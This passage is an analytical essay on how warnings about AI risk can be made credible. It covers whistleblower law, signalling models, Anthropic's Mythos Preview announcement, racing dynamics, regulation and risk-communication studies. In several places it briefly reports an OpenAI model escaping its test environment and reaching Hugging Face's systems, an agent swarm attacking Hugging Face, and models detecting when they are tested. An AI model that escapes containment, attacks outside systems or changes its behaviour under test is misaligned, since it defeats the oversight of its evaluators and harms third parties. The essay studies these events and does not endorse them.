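Ottaviani and Sørensen's rule helps explain why the first warning is the hardest to give. With a starting probability of 10 percent and evidence that is right 75 percent of the time, an expert who wants to look competent will not warn. But if someone else warns and listeners believe them, the probability rises to 25 percent, just enough for the next expert to report honestly. A second believed warning raises it to 50 percent, a third to 75 and a fourth to 90. By then, even an expert who sees evidence of safety does better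 by warning too, so further warnings add no information.

A joint letter protects its signatories because none of them has to take a public position alone. But the number of names can overstate the evidence, since many signatories may have relied on the same experiment and some may have signed because their colleagues did. A letter is more informative if it lists what each signatory has seen, or gives each one's own estimate, collected before they saw the others'. Scientists can also use joint letters to reassure the public, and those letters have the same weakness.

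### Legal protection for AI whistleblowers

Employees of AI companies may lose money or a job as well as standing. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to promise never to criticise the company, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

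American law had only partly changed by August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues reviewed it. No federal law specifically protected AI whistleblowers. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, but only by government employees. Most state laws, though not New York's, protect only reports of lawbreaking. California's SB 53 protects some AI employees who report safety risks, but only if the risk could cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage.

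Sayidali and colleagues give a recent example of the gap. During a cybersecurity evaluation, an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and told the government.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would extend the "substantial and specific" standard to the AI industry. Legisletter's *S. 1792* explains that employees could take a concern to Congress, the Justice Department or their boss, and that anyone who suffered retaliation could get their job back with double back pay. The bill was still in committee in June 2026. That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, now also covering contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which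 Congress almost always passes.

A third proposal, the Great American AI Act, is a bipartisan draft from June 2026 that would protect whistleblowers nationally but also restrict state AI laws for three years (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). That condition divides supporters of whistleblowers. In a letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025), a coalition of whistleblower groups had already argued that Congress should never trade such protections for limits on state law. They worry that states would lose the power to act while federal safety rules remained weak.

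Even a strong law would leave gaps. An employee who goes to a newspaper may get less protection than one who goes to Congress, so these bills help people alert officials more than warn the public. Courts have not required a danger to be catastrophic to count as "substantial and specific", but it is less clear how they would treat a 2 percent chance of a disaster, which is the kind of risk people are most reluctant to report. Retaliation is also hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the firing was unrelated to her objection and gave another reason, which she disputes.

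The AI researchers in Caviola and colleagues' study worried about criticism, and no law can make peers respect someone whose warning has not come true. These bills are written for people who report dangers, so they also would not help a researcher who thinks a danger is smaller than their employer or funders say, such as a scientist at a safety organisation who loses a grant for saying so.

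## Making a claim believable when the speaker has an interest

Legal protection gets more people to speak, but listeners still have to decide whether to believe a speaker who may profit from the message. An AI company that announces a danger could be trying to prevent a disaster, win customers or burden its rivals with new rules, and it might use the same words in each case.

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a biased adviser can convey through talk alone in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). Suppose a danger is equally likely to be at any level from 0 to 100, and a listener wants precautions to match it. The adviser knows the level but wants precautions to be 10 points stronger. If the listener believed exact figures, the adviser would add 10 to each. A listener who expected this would subtract 10, and the adviser would then add more, so the listener can't rely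 on exact figures.

A vaguer message can still be honest. If the adviser calls dangers below 30 "low" and the rest "high", the listener responds with precautions of 15 or 65, the middle of each range. When the danger is exactly 30, the adviser wants precautions of 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. The adviser prefers 15 when the danger is below 30 and 65 when it is above, and so has no reason to lie. The listener learns more from "low", which leaves a range of 30 points, than from "high", which leaves 70. If the adviser wants precautions to be 25 or more points stronger than the listener does, cheap talk conveys no information.

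Listeners learn the most from advice that goes against the adviser's known leaning. Randall Calvert made this point about political advisers in *The Value of Biased Information* (1985), and it applies to both warnings and reassurances.

### The same warning from three speakers

In this hypothetical example, listeners put the chance of a danger at 10 percent and then hear from one of three experts. The first is neutral. The second gains from alarm, perhaps by selling protection, and warns on slight evidence. The third loses from alarm, perhaps because they sell the product that may be dangerous, and warns only on strong evidence. The rates below are invented.

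| Expert | Warns if danger is real | Warns if there is none | Chance of danger after a warning | Chance after a reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Neutral** | 80% | 10% | 47% | 2.4% |
| **Gains from alarm** | 95% | 50% | 17% | 1.1% |
| **Loses by alarm** | 50% | 2% | 74% | 5.4% |

The neutral expert correctly warns of danger in 8 percent of all cases (80 percent of the 10 percent that are dangerous) and raises a false alarm in 9 percent (10 percent of the 90 percent that are safe). When this expert gives a warning, the chance of danger is therefore 8 in 17, or 47 percent. The expert who stands to lose from alarm gives the most persuasive warning and the least persuasive reassurance. That reassurance lowers the estimated chance of danger only from 10 to about 5 percent.

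Which expert is worth consulting depends on how likely danger must be before the listener takes precautions. Someone who takes them only above a 20 percent chance learns nothing useful from the expert who gains from alarm, since even a warning raises the chance only to 17 percent. Someone with a threshold of 3 percent would take precautions without hearing anyone. The expert who loses by alarm is useless to that person, because the chance stays above 5 percent even after that expert's reassurance. The expert who gains from alarm is then even more useful than the neutral one, because someone so ready to warn seldom gives reassurance when the danger is real.

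### Whether an AI company gains or loses by alarm

If listeners think an AI company is equally likely to gain or lose from alarm, its warning should raise their estimate of the risk from 10 to about 24 percent. That is much closer to the 17 percent they would reach if they knew the company gained from alarm than to the 74 percent they would reach if they knew it lost. An expert who gains from alarm warns about eight times as often as one who loses, so the warning is itself evidence that the company gains.

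The subject of a company's warning can help listeners decide whether to believe it. A company that says its model can break into almost any software is also saying that the model is capable, whereas one that says its model disobeyed instructions is admitting a defect. Either warning may lead to regulation, which normally costs a company money, but the company can still benefit if the rules cost its rivals more.

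The speaker's interest is easier to identify in a reassurance than in a warning. A company that sells a model nearly always gains when people think the model is safe, so a "low" rating in its own risk report should persuade outsiders less than the same rating from a neutral body.

### The announcement of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose hacking ability it said made it too dangerous to release to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic warned that such abilities would soon spread and that the consequences for economies and national security could be severe. It gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations to find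 and fix flaws in important software.

Anthropic described three examples of software flaws that developers had already fixed and that other programmers could check. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. A 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The third example was a chain of flaws in Linux that could give an ordinary user complete control of a machine.

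They could not check most of the rest. According to a daily.dev summary of Anthropic's technical post, over 99 percent of the flaws had not been fixed. Publishing them would have helped attackers, so for many Anthropic published only a *cryptographic hash*, a short code computed from a text. Nobody can work out the text from the code, but anyone who later sees the text can recompute the code and confirm that the text has not changed.

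A hash commits Anthropic to the text it wrote in April, but outsiders cannot tell whether the flaw is serious or even real until Anthropic releases that text. Anthropic could also reveal only its best findings and leave the other hashes unexplained. Outsiders should therefore consider how many of the hashes it eventually explains, as well as how impressive those findings are.

A government body soon tested the model independently. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73 percent of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which the institute thinks would take a person 20 hours. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

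These results confirm that Mythos Preview was unusually good at hacking, but the institute did not check the thousands of flaws. It cautioned that it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems, because its simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

Later tests supported Anthropic's prediction that such abilities would spread. The AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also completed the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts, while a newer version of Mythos Preview did so in 6. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. That figure comes from Anthropic, but dozens of partners could have contradicted it.

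Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, called the announcement "fear-based marketing". Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that he compared Anthropic to someone who builds a bomb, threatens to drop it and then says, "we will sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million." But Anthropic had promised participants up to $100 million in free use of the model, although it planned to charge them afterwards. It had also published the model's record scores on programming tests, which a warning about security flaws did not need.

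Altman has interests too, since OpenAI benefits if customers dismiss a competitor's announcement. He had also issued frightening warnings himself. In a 2015 blog post quoted in Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

Even if Altman's charge is true, the warning could be too. The institute's tests are evidence of what the model can do, whatever Anthropic's motives were. Motives matter more for claims that nobody could check in April, such as how many of the unfixed flaws were serious. They also matter in judging the decision to withhold the model, which kept it from attackers but also made it look exclusive. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* that the restriction sounded necessary.

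### When a true warning speeds up a rival

Even a warning that everyone believes can do harm, because it may reveal to a competitor that the speaker is ahead. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) begins with the Mythos Preview announcement and models this problem mathematically.

In Ding's numerical example, one laboratory in five finds verifiable evidence that its AI is dangerous. Advanced projects find such evidence more often, so 70 percent of the laboratories with it are advanced, compared with 10 percent of those without it. A laboratory with evidence can stay silent or warn the public. If it warns, defenders respond, for example by fixing software, and the chance of an accident falls by 3 percentage points.

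A rival also sees the warning and can either keep to its planned pace or accelerate. If the danger is real, accelerating raises the chance of an accident by 4 percentage points. The rival gains 10 units from catching up with an advanced laboratory but nothing from catching up with a less advanced one. It loses 3 units by accelerating, plus another 3 if the danger is confirmed, because an accident would hurt the rival too. After a verified warning, accelerating therefore loses the rival 6 units, so it breaks even when there is a 60 percent chance that the sender is advanced.

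If every laboratory with evidence had to report it, that chance would be 70 percent and the rival would always accelerate. But these warnings are voluntary, and advanced laboratories stay silent more often because they lose 3 units each time the rival accelerates, while the others lose 1.

The rival knows that some advanced laboratories stay silent, so it treats a warning as weaker evidence of progress. If it accelerated after every warning, so many advanced laboratories would stay silent that accelerating would no longer be worthwhile. In equilibrium, there is exactly a 60 percent chance that a laboratory issuing a warning is advanced, and the rival accelerates after some warnings but not others.

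A government might try to draw out more warnings by rewarding them. The table shows what happens in Ding's example as the reward rises.

| Reward for warning (units) | 0 | 1.725 | 3.25 | 6.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Advanced laboratories with evidence that warn** | 3% | 11% | 18% | 33% |
| **Other laboratories with evidence that warn** | 5% | 18% | 28% | 50% |
| **Warnings after which the rival accelerates** | 11% | 38% | 61% | 100% |
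| **Change in the chance of an accident (percentage points)** | −0.020 | −0.039 | −0.024 | +0.077 |

A modest reward makes an accident less likely, but a large one causes so much racing that the public would be safer with no warnings. The changes are small partly because few projects produce a warning. Without warnings, the chance of an accident in this example is 3.6 percent.

As the reward rises from 0 to 3.25 units, the share of warnings that lead the rival to accelerate rises from 11 to 61 percent. An official who looked only at the published warnings would miss this increase, because every warning remains true and the chance that it comes from an advanced laboratory stays at 60 percent.

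Ding also proves that voluntary warnings reduce the risk of an accident if a lower risk is all the laboratory gains from them. The laboratory pays for the report and suffers from the rival's response, so it would not warn unless the extra defence lowered the risk more than the extra racing raised it. This strengthens Altman's charge, because publicity is an outside reward. If a warning is partly marketing, it is no longer guaranteed to reduce the risk, even if every word is true.

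The model does not exactly fit the Mythos Preview announcement, because OpenAI could read Anthropic's published scores and did not need to infer progress from the warning. Ding writes that no one can tell from public records whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. But AI companies do respond to signs of progress elsewhere. OpenAI reported that it began a targeted effort on a famous mathematics problem, the Navier–Stokes problem, within days of hearing rumours of an outside breakthrough.

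An actual accident might not slow a race either. In the model from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a limited disaster changes little when the winner takes nearly everything, unless the disaster leads to new rules such as legal liability. A disaster can even speed up the race if developers think their own AI would be safer than a rival's.

### When rivals suspect exaggeration

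Ding assumes that the rival accepts the evidence of danger. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, drops that assumption. In its model, two AI laboratories each have a private warning system, and each decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. Because both fear losing their place in the race, they may set such high thresholds for action that even a compelling warning does not lead them to act together.

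A laboratory that shows a rival only its most alarming evidence, hoping to be believed, can make the rival trust that evidence less. Suppose a test gives an alarming result for half of dangerous models and a tenth of safe ones. If the laboratory chooses one such test in advance and the result is alarming, a 10 percent chance that the model is dangerous rises to 36 percent. If it runs ten independent tests and publishes only one alarming result, the chance rises to just 15 percent, because about 65 percent of safe models would also produce at least one alarming result in ten tests. A rival who does not know how many tests the laboratory ran may assume it ran many. The laboratory would avoid this problem by publishing all ten results.

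The paper also finds that a warning is most credible when the rival is close to verifying the evidence itself. One likely reason is that such a rival would soon expose an exaggeration. OpenAI was in roughly this position, since GPT-5.5 later completed the same simulated attack as Mythos Preview. But in Ding's model, rivals accelerate when they still have a chance of catching up, so the company best placed to confirm a warning may also be the one most tempted to race.

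### Jacob Coxon's resignation

A speaker can also make a claim more believable by giving something up. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who did research on training AI models, resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) put the number of views at 169 million five days later.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any of his shares. Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (2026) reports that the company was preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Coxon said that he no longer had anything to gain by raising Anthropic's value, and that the fears of people building AI were "not a marketing stunt".

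His resignation is a *costly signal*, an act that persuades because someone who did not believe the message would be unlikely to make the same sacrifice. If 2 percent of researchers who were frightened would give up their shares to warn the public, but only 0.1 percent of those who were not frightened would, a listener who first gave even odds that he was sincere should now be about 95 percent sure.

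Coxon can be sincere and still be wrong. John Gummer gave good evidence that he believed beef was safe when he offered his daughter a burger, but he was wrong. Jones complains that Coxon said little about how AI would wipe out humanity and offered no evidence. Coxon told Axios that models can detect when they are being tested and that recent hacking incidents had made the danger clear, but researchers had already published evidence of both.

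One resignation is also weak evidence of what most researchers think. If an industry had 5,000 researchers and only one in 1,000 became frightened enough to quit over a danger that was actually small, about five would resign, and the public would hear only from them.

Coxon's sacrifice was also limited. He kept his shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, and a large audience can bring a young researcher donations and job offers. The shares could make his warning more believable if alarm about AI lowers their value, or less believable if it advertises OpenAI's product.

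Coxon also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, though he worried that pressure to race would lead it to cut corners in future. By Calvert's reasoning, his statement that he had seen no compromise may be the most believable thing he said about the company, because someone who has just resigned in protest has a strong reason to say the opposite.

Two Anthropic employees publicly supported parts of his account. Besides giving the extinction estimate that Jones attacked, Evan Hubinger wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. Hubinger's admission is harder to dismiss as marketing than his estimate, because an extinction estimate might advertise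 the power of a company's products, while admitting that the company has no plan for controlling them is unlikely to help it sell shares.

Amodei replied that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, then published a plan under which Anthropic would keep building AI. The two men seem to disagree less about how dangerous AI is than about what someone who fears it should do. Coxon said Anthropic's staff understand the risks but believe no rival would act as responsibly. An employee who stays may therefore be as frightened as one who leaves, so the decision to stay should not reassure listeners.

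### Calls to slow down and the charge of regulatory capture

In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face. He proposed three steps, the first of which was to place evaluators inside each leading company. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits, and democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states.

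Only the first step placed an immediate burden on Anthropic, because the company promised to admit evaluators whatever its rivals did. The other two depend on other people, and Amodei wrote that coordination would let companies slow down "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That is a sensible argument for coordination, but it also means that he gives up little by calling for it. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares.

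Amodei's second essay, in November, came with more costly acts, including delaying the training of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks. He also proposed a legal "speed limit" on using AI to build more advanced AI. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Pacing 2.0* that a 14-day version of this limit was already in force inside Anthropic.

Critics replied that the company might profit from the rules it wanted. Economists use the term *regulatory capture* when an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. Jones suspects AI companies of seeking laws that raise costs to hinder their rivals, and The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, 'Regulate Me, Please!'* (2026) asks who would benefit most from Amodei's proposals.

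If safety audits cost every developer $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.1 percent of it on them, while one with $500 million would spend 10 percent. The large company might gain more from weaker competition than it paid for the audits. A rule that applied only to the largest developers would not have this effect. A general slowdown could also protect whichever company is ahead when it begins, and Karpf thinks Anthropic is currently winning.

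Amodei's rivals had reason to object if his plan mainly helped Anthropic, yet Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably in September. ABC11 reports that Altman acknowledged AI could go "very badly". Altman's support is more informative because he had dismissed Anthropic's alarm as marketing five months earlier. But it doesn't rule out capture at the expense of smaller companies, since all the large ones could benefit from that. It also required little of him. OpenAI had told reporters that on 28 August it began training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one.

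A company can profit from a rule that the public needs, so Amodei's interest does not show that the danger is small. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls President Trump a fool for saying no regulation is needed, but does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Listeners can likewise accept a company's evidence of danger and let someone with less at stake choose the precautions.

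### Outside testing

Independent tests help most when listeners distrust the speaker. In the earlier example, a warning from the expert who gains from alarm raised the estimated chance of danger from 10 to 17 percent. If a neutral tester then examines the evidence separately and also warns, the estimate rises to 63 percent. A reassurance from the expert who loses from alarm left the estimate at 5.4 percent, and a neutral tester's reassurance would lower it to 1.2 percent.

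These figures assume that the tester's errors are independent of the speaker's and that the tester would have published either result. The AI Security Institute's work on Mythos Preview was more useful than a review of Anthropic's announcement would have been, because the institute ran the model on its own simulated networks.

### Confidential channels

A company that fears helping its rivals can report a danger privately to the people who can fix it. Ding adds this channel to the example, with a reward of 3.25 units for using it. Confidential reports reach fewer defenders, so each lowers the chance of an accident by 2 points, compared with 3 for a public warning. About a third of the advanced laboratories that report choose this channel. The rival then accelerates after only 8 percent of public warnings, down from 61 percent, and more laboratories of both kinds report. Overall, warnings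 reduce the chance of an accident by 0.159 points, more than six times as much as before.

This result holds only if the rival never learns of the confidential reports. The public would not hear about them either, so the channel helps defenders more than it helps citizens decide what to believe. Ding suggests also requiring laboratories to file confidential records of their tests with an oversight body or outside evaluator. That reviewer could compare what a company found with what it announced, to detect both hidden and exaggerated dangers.

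### Binding commitments

A promise is more believable when breaking it would cost more than keeping it. If G is what a company gains by breaking its promise, q the chance that someone finds out and F the penalty, the company has a financial reason to keep the promise only when

qF > G

If skipping a delay would earn a company $1 billion and evaluators would detect this 80 percent of the time, the penalty has to exceed $1.25 billion to deter it. Amodei compares his embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf objects that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. Evaluators with good access make detection more likely, but without a penalty a company risks only embarrassment. Anthropic could also abandon its own 14-day limit at any time, which it could not do if the limit were law.

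Some legal penalties make companies' statements less informative. Nolan points out that Anthropic and OpenAI will have to disclose risks, perhaps including existential ones, in the documents they file before selling shares. Investors are more likely to sue over a risk a company left out than one it included. Companies therefore tend to list every risk they can think of, so a mention of extinction would be weak evidence of what their managers believe.

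Liability can make it expensive for a developer to give a reassurance it doesn't believe. Suppose releasing a model now is worth an extra $100 million to its developer, and the feared harm would cost $10 billion. If the developer accepts full liability and thinks the chance of harm is 0.1 percent, it expects to pay $10 million, so releasing the model is worthwhile. If it privately thinks the chance is 5 percent, it expects to pay $500 million and would do better to wait. Accepting liability is then good evidence that the developer believes its reassurance.

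A developer's promise to pay for harm stops making its claims believable when the harm could exceed what the company is worth. A developer worth $50 billion cannot pay for $200 billion in damage, and after a catastrophe that nobody survived, there would be no one to pay. For dangers on that scale, a developer has to give something up beforehand, for example by granting an outside tester the legal power to delay a release.

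## Wording the message and correcting it later

Vague wording can make a warning less useful even when listeners are ready to believe the speaker. The same expert might say "AI could be catastrophic" or "there is a 10 percent chance that AI will kill a billion people by 2036," but only the second statement lets listeners judge how worried to be and gives them something to check later.

### Giving a number as well as advice

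Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, psychologists at the University of Washington, compared two ways of getting people to heed warnings after false alarms: warning less often, as Roulston and Smith had suggested, and stating the probability. They published the experiment in 2015, and *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) describes it in full.

The researchers analysed the choices of 354 students who each ran an imaginary road maintenance company for 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000 a night. Leaving them unsalted cost nothing on a mild night and $5,000 on a freezing one, so salting was worthwhile when the chance of freezing was 20 percent or more. A control group saw only the forecast temperature. Everyone else also got advice from a computer program, which recommended salting when the chance of freezing reached 10, 20, 30 or 40 percent, depending on the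 group. Half of the players who got advice also saw the probability of freezing.

| Program's threshold for advising salt | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nights on which it advised salt** | 56 | 45 | 30 | 15 |
| **False alarm ratio** | 68% | 64% | 60% | 53% |
| **Compliance, advice only** | 1.05 | 1.11 | 1.10 | 0.99 |
| **Compliance, advice and probability** | 1.06 | 1.20 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
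| **Average cost per night, advice only** | $1,084 | $1,050 | $1,033 | $1,042 |
| **Average cost per night, advice and probability** | $1,028 | $991 | $994 | $997 |

A compliance score of 1.00 means that players agreed with the advice as often as the control group would have by chance, and 1.20 means 20 percent more often. LeClerc calculated the costs from the probabilities, so lucky guesses did not count.

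Lowering the threshold from 20 to 10 percent added nine false alarms. Across players with and without the number, compliance fell from 1.16 to 1.05, and trust fell from 2.63 to 2.33 on a six-point scale. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports that LeClerc and Joslyn considered the effect moderate. At a 40 percent threshold, the program failed to advise salt on 11 of the 18 freezing nights, and its advice no longer influenced anyone.

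Telling players the probability helped more than warning them less often. At the 20 percent threshold, stating the probability saved players about $59 a night and raised compliance from 1.11 to 1.20. Raising the threshold to 30 percent without giving a number saved about $16, a difference that could be due to chance, and did not improve compliance. Players who had only the advice did worse than they would have by salting every night for $1,000.

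When the advice was over-cautious, at the 10 percent threshold, including the number barely changed compliance but improved decisions, probably because players could see which alarms to ignore. The experiment covered only a narrow range of false alarm ratios, from 53 to 68 percent, and nobody was in danger.

A stated probability can also lead people to do too little. In another of LeClerc's experiments, 286 students decided whether to buy special salt for a night that might bring extreme cold. The salt was worth buying if the chance was 17 percent or more. When the chance was 24 percent, only 18 percent of the students who saw that figure bought the salt, compared with 74 percent of those who saw just the expected temperature. A third group learned that the odds of extreme cold were 9.5 times those on a typical winter night, and 91 percent of them bought it. But relative odds also caused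 needless alarm. When the chance was 10 percent, too low to justify the cost, 41 percent of that group bought the salt.

An AI expert who says only "10 percent" may therefore sound as if they mean "probably not". Relative odds are a poor substitute, because AI catastrophes have no normal rate to compare with, and "three times as likely as last year" could mean a rise from 0.1 to 0.3 percent or from 10 to 30 percent. In LeClerc's earlier experiments, players made their best decisions when they had both the probability and advice, and the advice was most useful when the probability was low. A speaker who gives a low probability should also say what action it justifies.

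### Admitting uncertainty

Speakers often hide uncertainty because they expect it to weaken the message. In May and June 2020, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Doug Kriner tested this in five experiments about COVID-19 projections with more than 6,000 American adults. Cornell University's *Sensational COVID-19 communication erodes confidence in science* (2020) reports that alarming accounts raised support for using the projections to guide policy by 21 percent, mostly among people who knew less about science. A magazine used this alarming style when it called Georgia's reopening an "experiment in human sacrifice".

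Dolan (2020) reports in *Democratic criticism of COVID-19 models — but not Republican criticism — erodes public trust* that messages acknowledging uncertainty were less persuasive than fatalistic ones. But people who read that scientists had reversed a projection trusted science less. Kriner concluded that playing down uncertainty can rally support in the short term but do damage later, when new data contradict the message.

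Kreps and Kriner did not show the same people a confident prediction and then its reversal, so they could not tell whether an early caveat would have reduced the damage. Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns tested this in two stages in *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*. In December 2020 they told 2,165 British adults about an imaginary COVID-19 vaccine. Some read a single figure for its safety or its effectiveness, and others read the same figure with a range around it. Later in the survey, they told everyone that the true result was at the bad end of that range. Serious side effects, for example, turned out to affect 6 people in 10,000 instead of 2.

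At the first stage, seeing a range did not make people less willing to get vaccinated. At the second, people who had seen a range for effectiveness were more willing to get vaccinated than people who had seen only the figure that proved too optimistic. The result for safety was similar but not statistically significant. The range did less to protect people's opinion of the vaccine, which fell about as far in most groups whether or not they had seen one. All the changes were small, and most of the sample already wanted a vaccine, so the study is stronger evidence that a range is harmless than that it helps much.

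*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) compared expressing uncertainty in words with giving a numerical range, in experiments that included one on the BBC News website. As Stedtnitz and colleagues summarise the results, words lowered trust in both the figure and its source, while ranges did not. They add that people react worst when the uncertainty comes from experts disagreeing with each other, as much of the uncertainty about AI does. In *Expert Disagreement* (2017), the risk communication consultant Peter Sandman advises experts who cannot credibly claim a consensus to admit the uncertainty instead of becoming "dueling Ph.D.s". Sandman used to ask clients' experts for their opponents' best arguments, and found that surprisingly many thought the question unfair. An AI expert who presents those arguments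 in public before an opponent does at least controls how listeners first hear about the disagreement.

Whether a caveat helps may depend on what the audience already believes. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, found that admitting uncertainty reduces trust more when the evidence agrees with people's existing beliefs. A German survey, *Assessment of German Public Attitudes Toward Health Communications*, found that most people preferred officials to be open about uncertainty, and that uncertain wording seemed especially good at motivating people who were sceptical of the COVID-19 restrictions. An AI warning that admits uncertainty may therefore disappoint people who are already frightened and work best with doubters, who are usually the people the speaker needs to persuade.

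### Telling people that the advice may change

Estimates about AI go out of date within months, so a speaker should expect to revise them. Gretton, Meyers and colleagues (2021), in *A brief forewarning intervention overcomes negative effects of salient changes*, tested whether a few sentences could prepare people for changes in guidance. They showed 1,399 Americans four short passages about COVID-19 guidance. One version stressed how the guidance had changed, for instance on masks, and the other stressed how it had stayed the same. Some participants first read a message explaining that science improves as better evidence arrives, and that officials who always follow the best evidence will have to change their advice. The message also asked them to imagine being such an official.

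The table shows how much expertise people credited to public health authorities, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Passages stressed consistency | Passages stressed change |
|---|---|---|
| **No forewarning** | 5.30 | 4.91 |
| **Forewarning** | 5.01 | 5.09 |

Reminders of change lowered the rating by 0.39 points when people had not been forewarned, but made no significant difference when they had. Ratings of trustworthiness followed the same pattern, and the forewarning also prevented a drop in people's intentions to get vaccinated.

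However, the forewarning closed the gap partly by lowering the ratings of authorities whose advice had not changed. It raised the expertise rating by 0.18 points when the passages stressed change and lowered it by 0.29 when they stressed consistency. On those averages, a speaker who wants to seem expert benefits from giving the forewarning only if a change is at least 62 percent likely. The same calculation for trustworthiness gives 40 percent. These break-even points are rough, but for an AI developer who will release a stronger model within months, the likelihood of a change is well above both.

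The participants read the forewarning just minutes before the reminders, and the real changes had happened months earlier. Nobody has shown that a forewarning will protect a speaker who changes position six months later, so it is safer to repeat the explanation when the change comes.

### Colour codes and other graded scales

Many warning services use a few levels instead of a probability. New Zealand's weather service, for example, issues orange warnings and reserves red for the most serious ones. A colour is quick to understand, and officials can agree beforehand what each colour requires. But a colour combines how likely the weather is with how bad it would be, so residents cannot tell whether a gale is probable or a disaster is possible.

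In April 2026 forecasters put a widespread red warning over New Zealand's North Island because a former tropical cyclone, Vaianu, might be severe and its track was uncertain. Some councils in Hawke's Bay declared emergencies, but one mayor refused and suggested that the country was becoming "woke" about such declarations. Eaves, Dyer and Renwick recount this in *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems*. They worry that people could now talk this way about any future emergency and judge warnings by their politics.

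When a cyclone's track is uncertain, a red warning over a wide area is almost unavoidable. If the cyclone will devastate one of five districts and forecasters cannot tell which, each district has a 20 percent chance. That may well justify a red warning in all five, but four will see little damage, and their residents may conclude that the forecasters exaggerated. A warning of "a one-in-five chance of severe damage here" would have prepared them for that outcome.

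Officials are also under pressure to choose the higher level, since they can expect more blame for a disaster under an orange warning than for a red warning followed by little damage. Suppose a service issues 10 red warnings, 8 of which are followed by severe damage, and 40 orange ones, of which 8 are. If it promotes the 10 most worrying orange storms to red, and 3 of those bring severe damage, the share of red warnings followed by severe damage falls from 80 to 55 percent. The share for orange also falls, from 20 to about 17 percent, because the promoted storms were more likely to be severe than those left behind. Both colours now indicate less danger, although the weather is the same. Officials may then feel they need a new level above red.

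AI developers rate the risk of their own products, so the pressure on them is mostly to keep the rating low. Anthropic resisted this pressure when it raised its rating from "very low but not negligible" to "low". But without published boundaries between the levels, outsiders cannot tell whether its estimate of the risk doubled or grew tenfold. A scale is most useful when each level's probability range, severity and required action are set before anyone has to choose a level.

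### The case for sounding certain

Some people who campaign for limits on AI think it is a mistake to word warnings this carefully. They argue that politicians hear urgent demands every day and will ignore one qualified with ranges and conditions, and that if the danger is close, a loss of credibility in five years hardly matters. They add that only technical experts, who do not pass laws, will notice an overstatement.

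Kreps and Kriner's results agree with part of this, since the alarming accounts won more support. The 1976 swine flu warning also led a government to act after officials had removed the scientists' doubts from it. But officials who believed an epidemic was certain had little reason to plan when they would reconsider.

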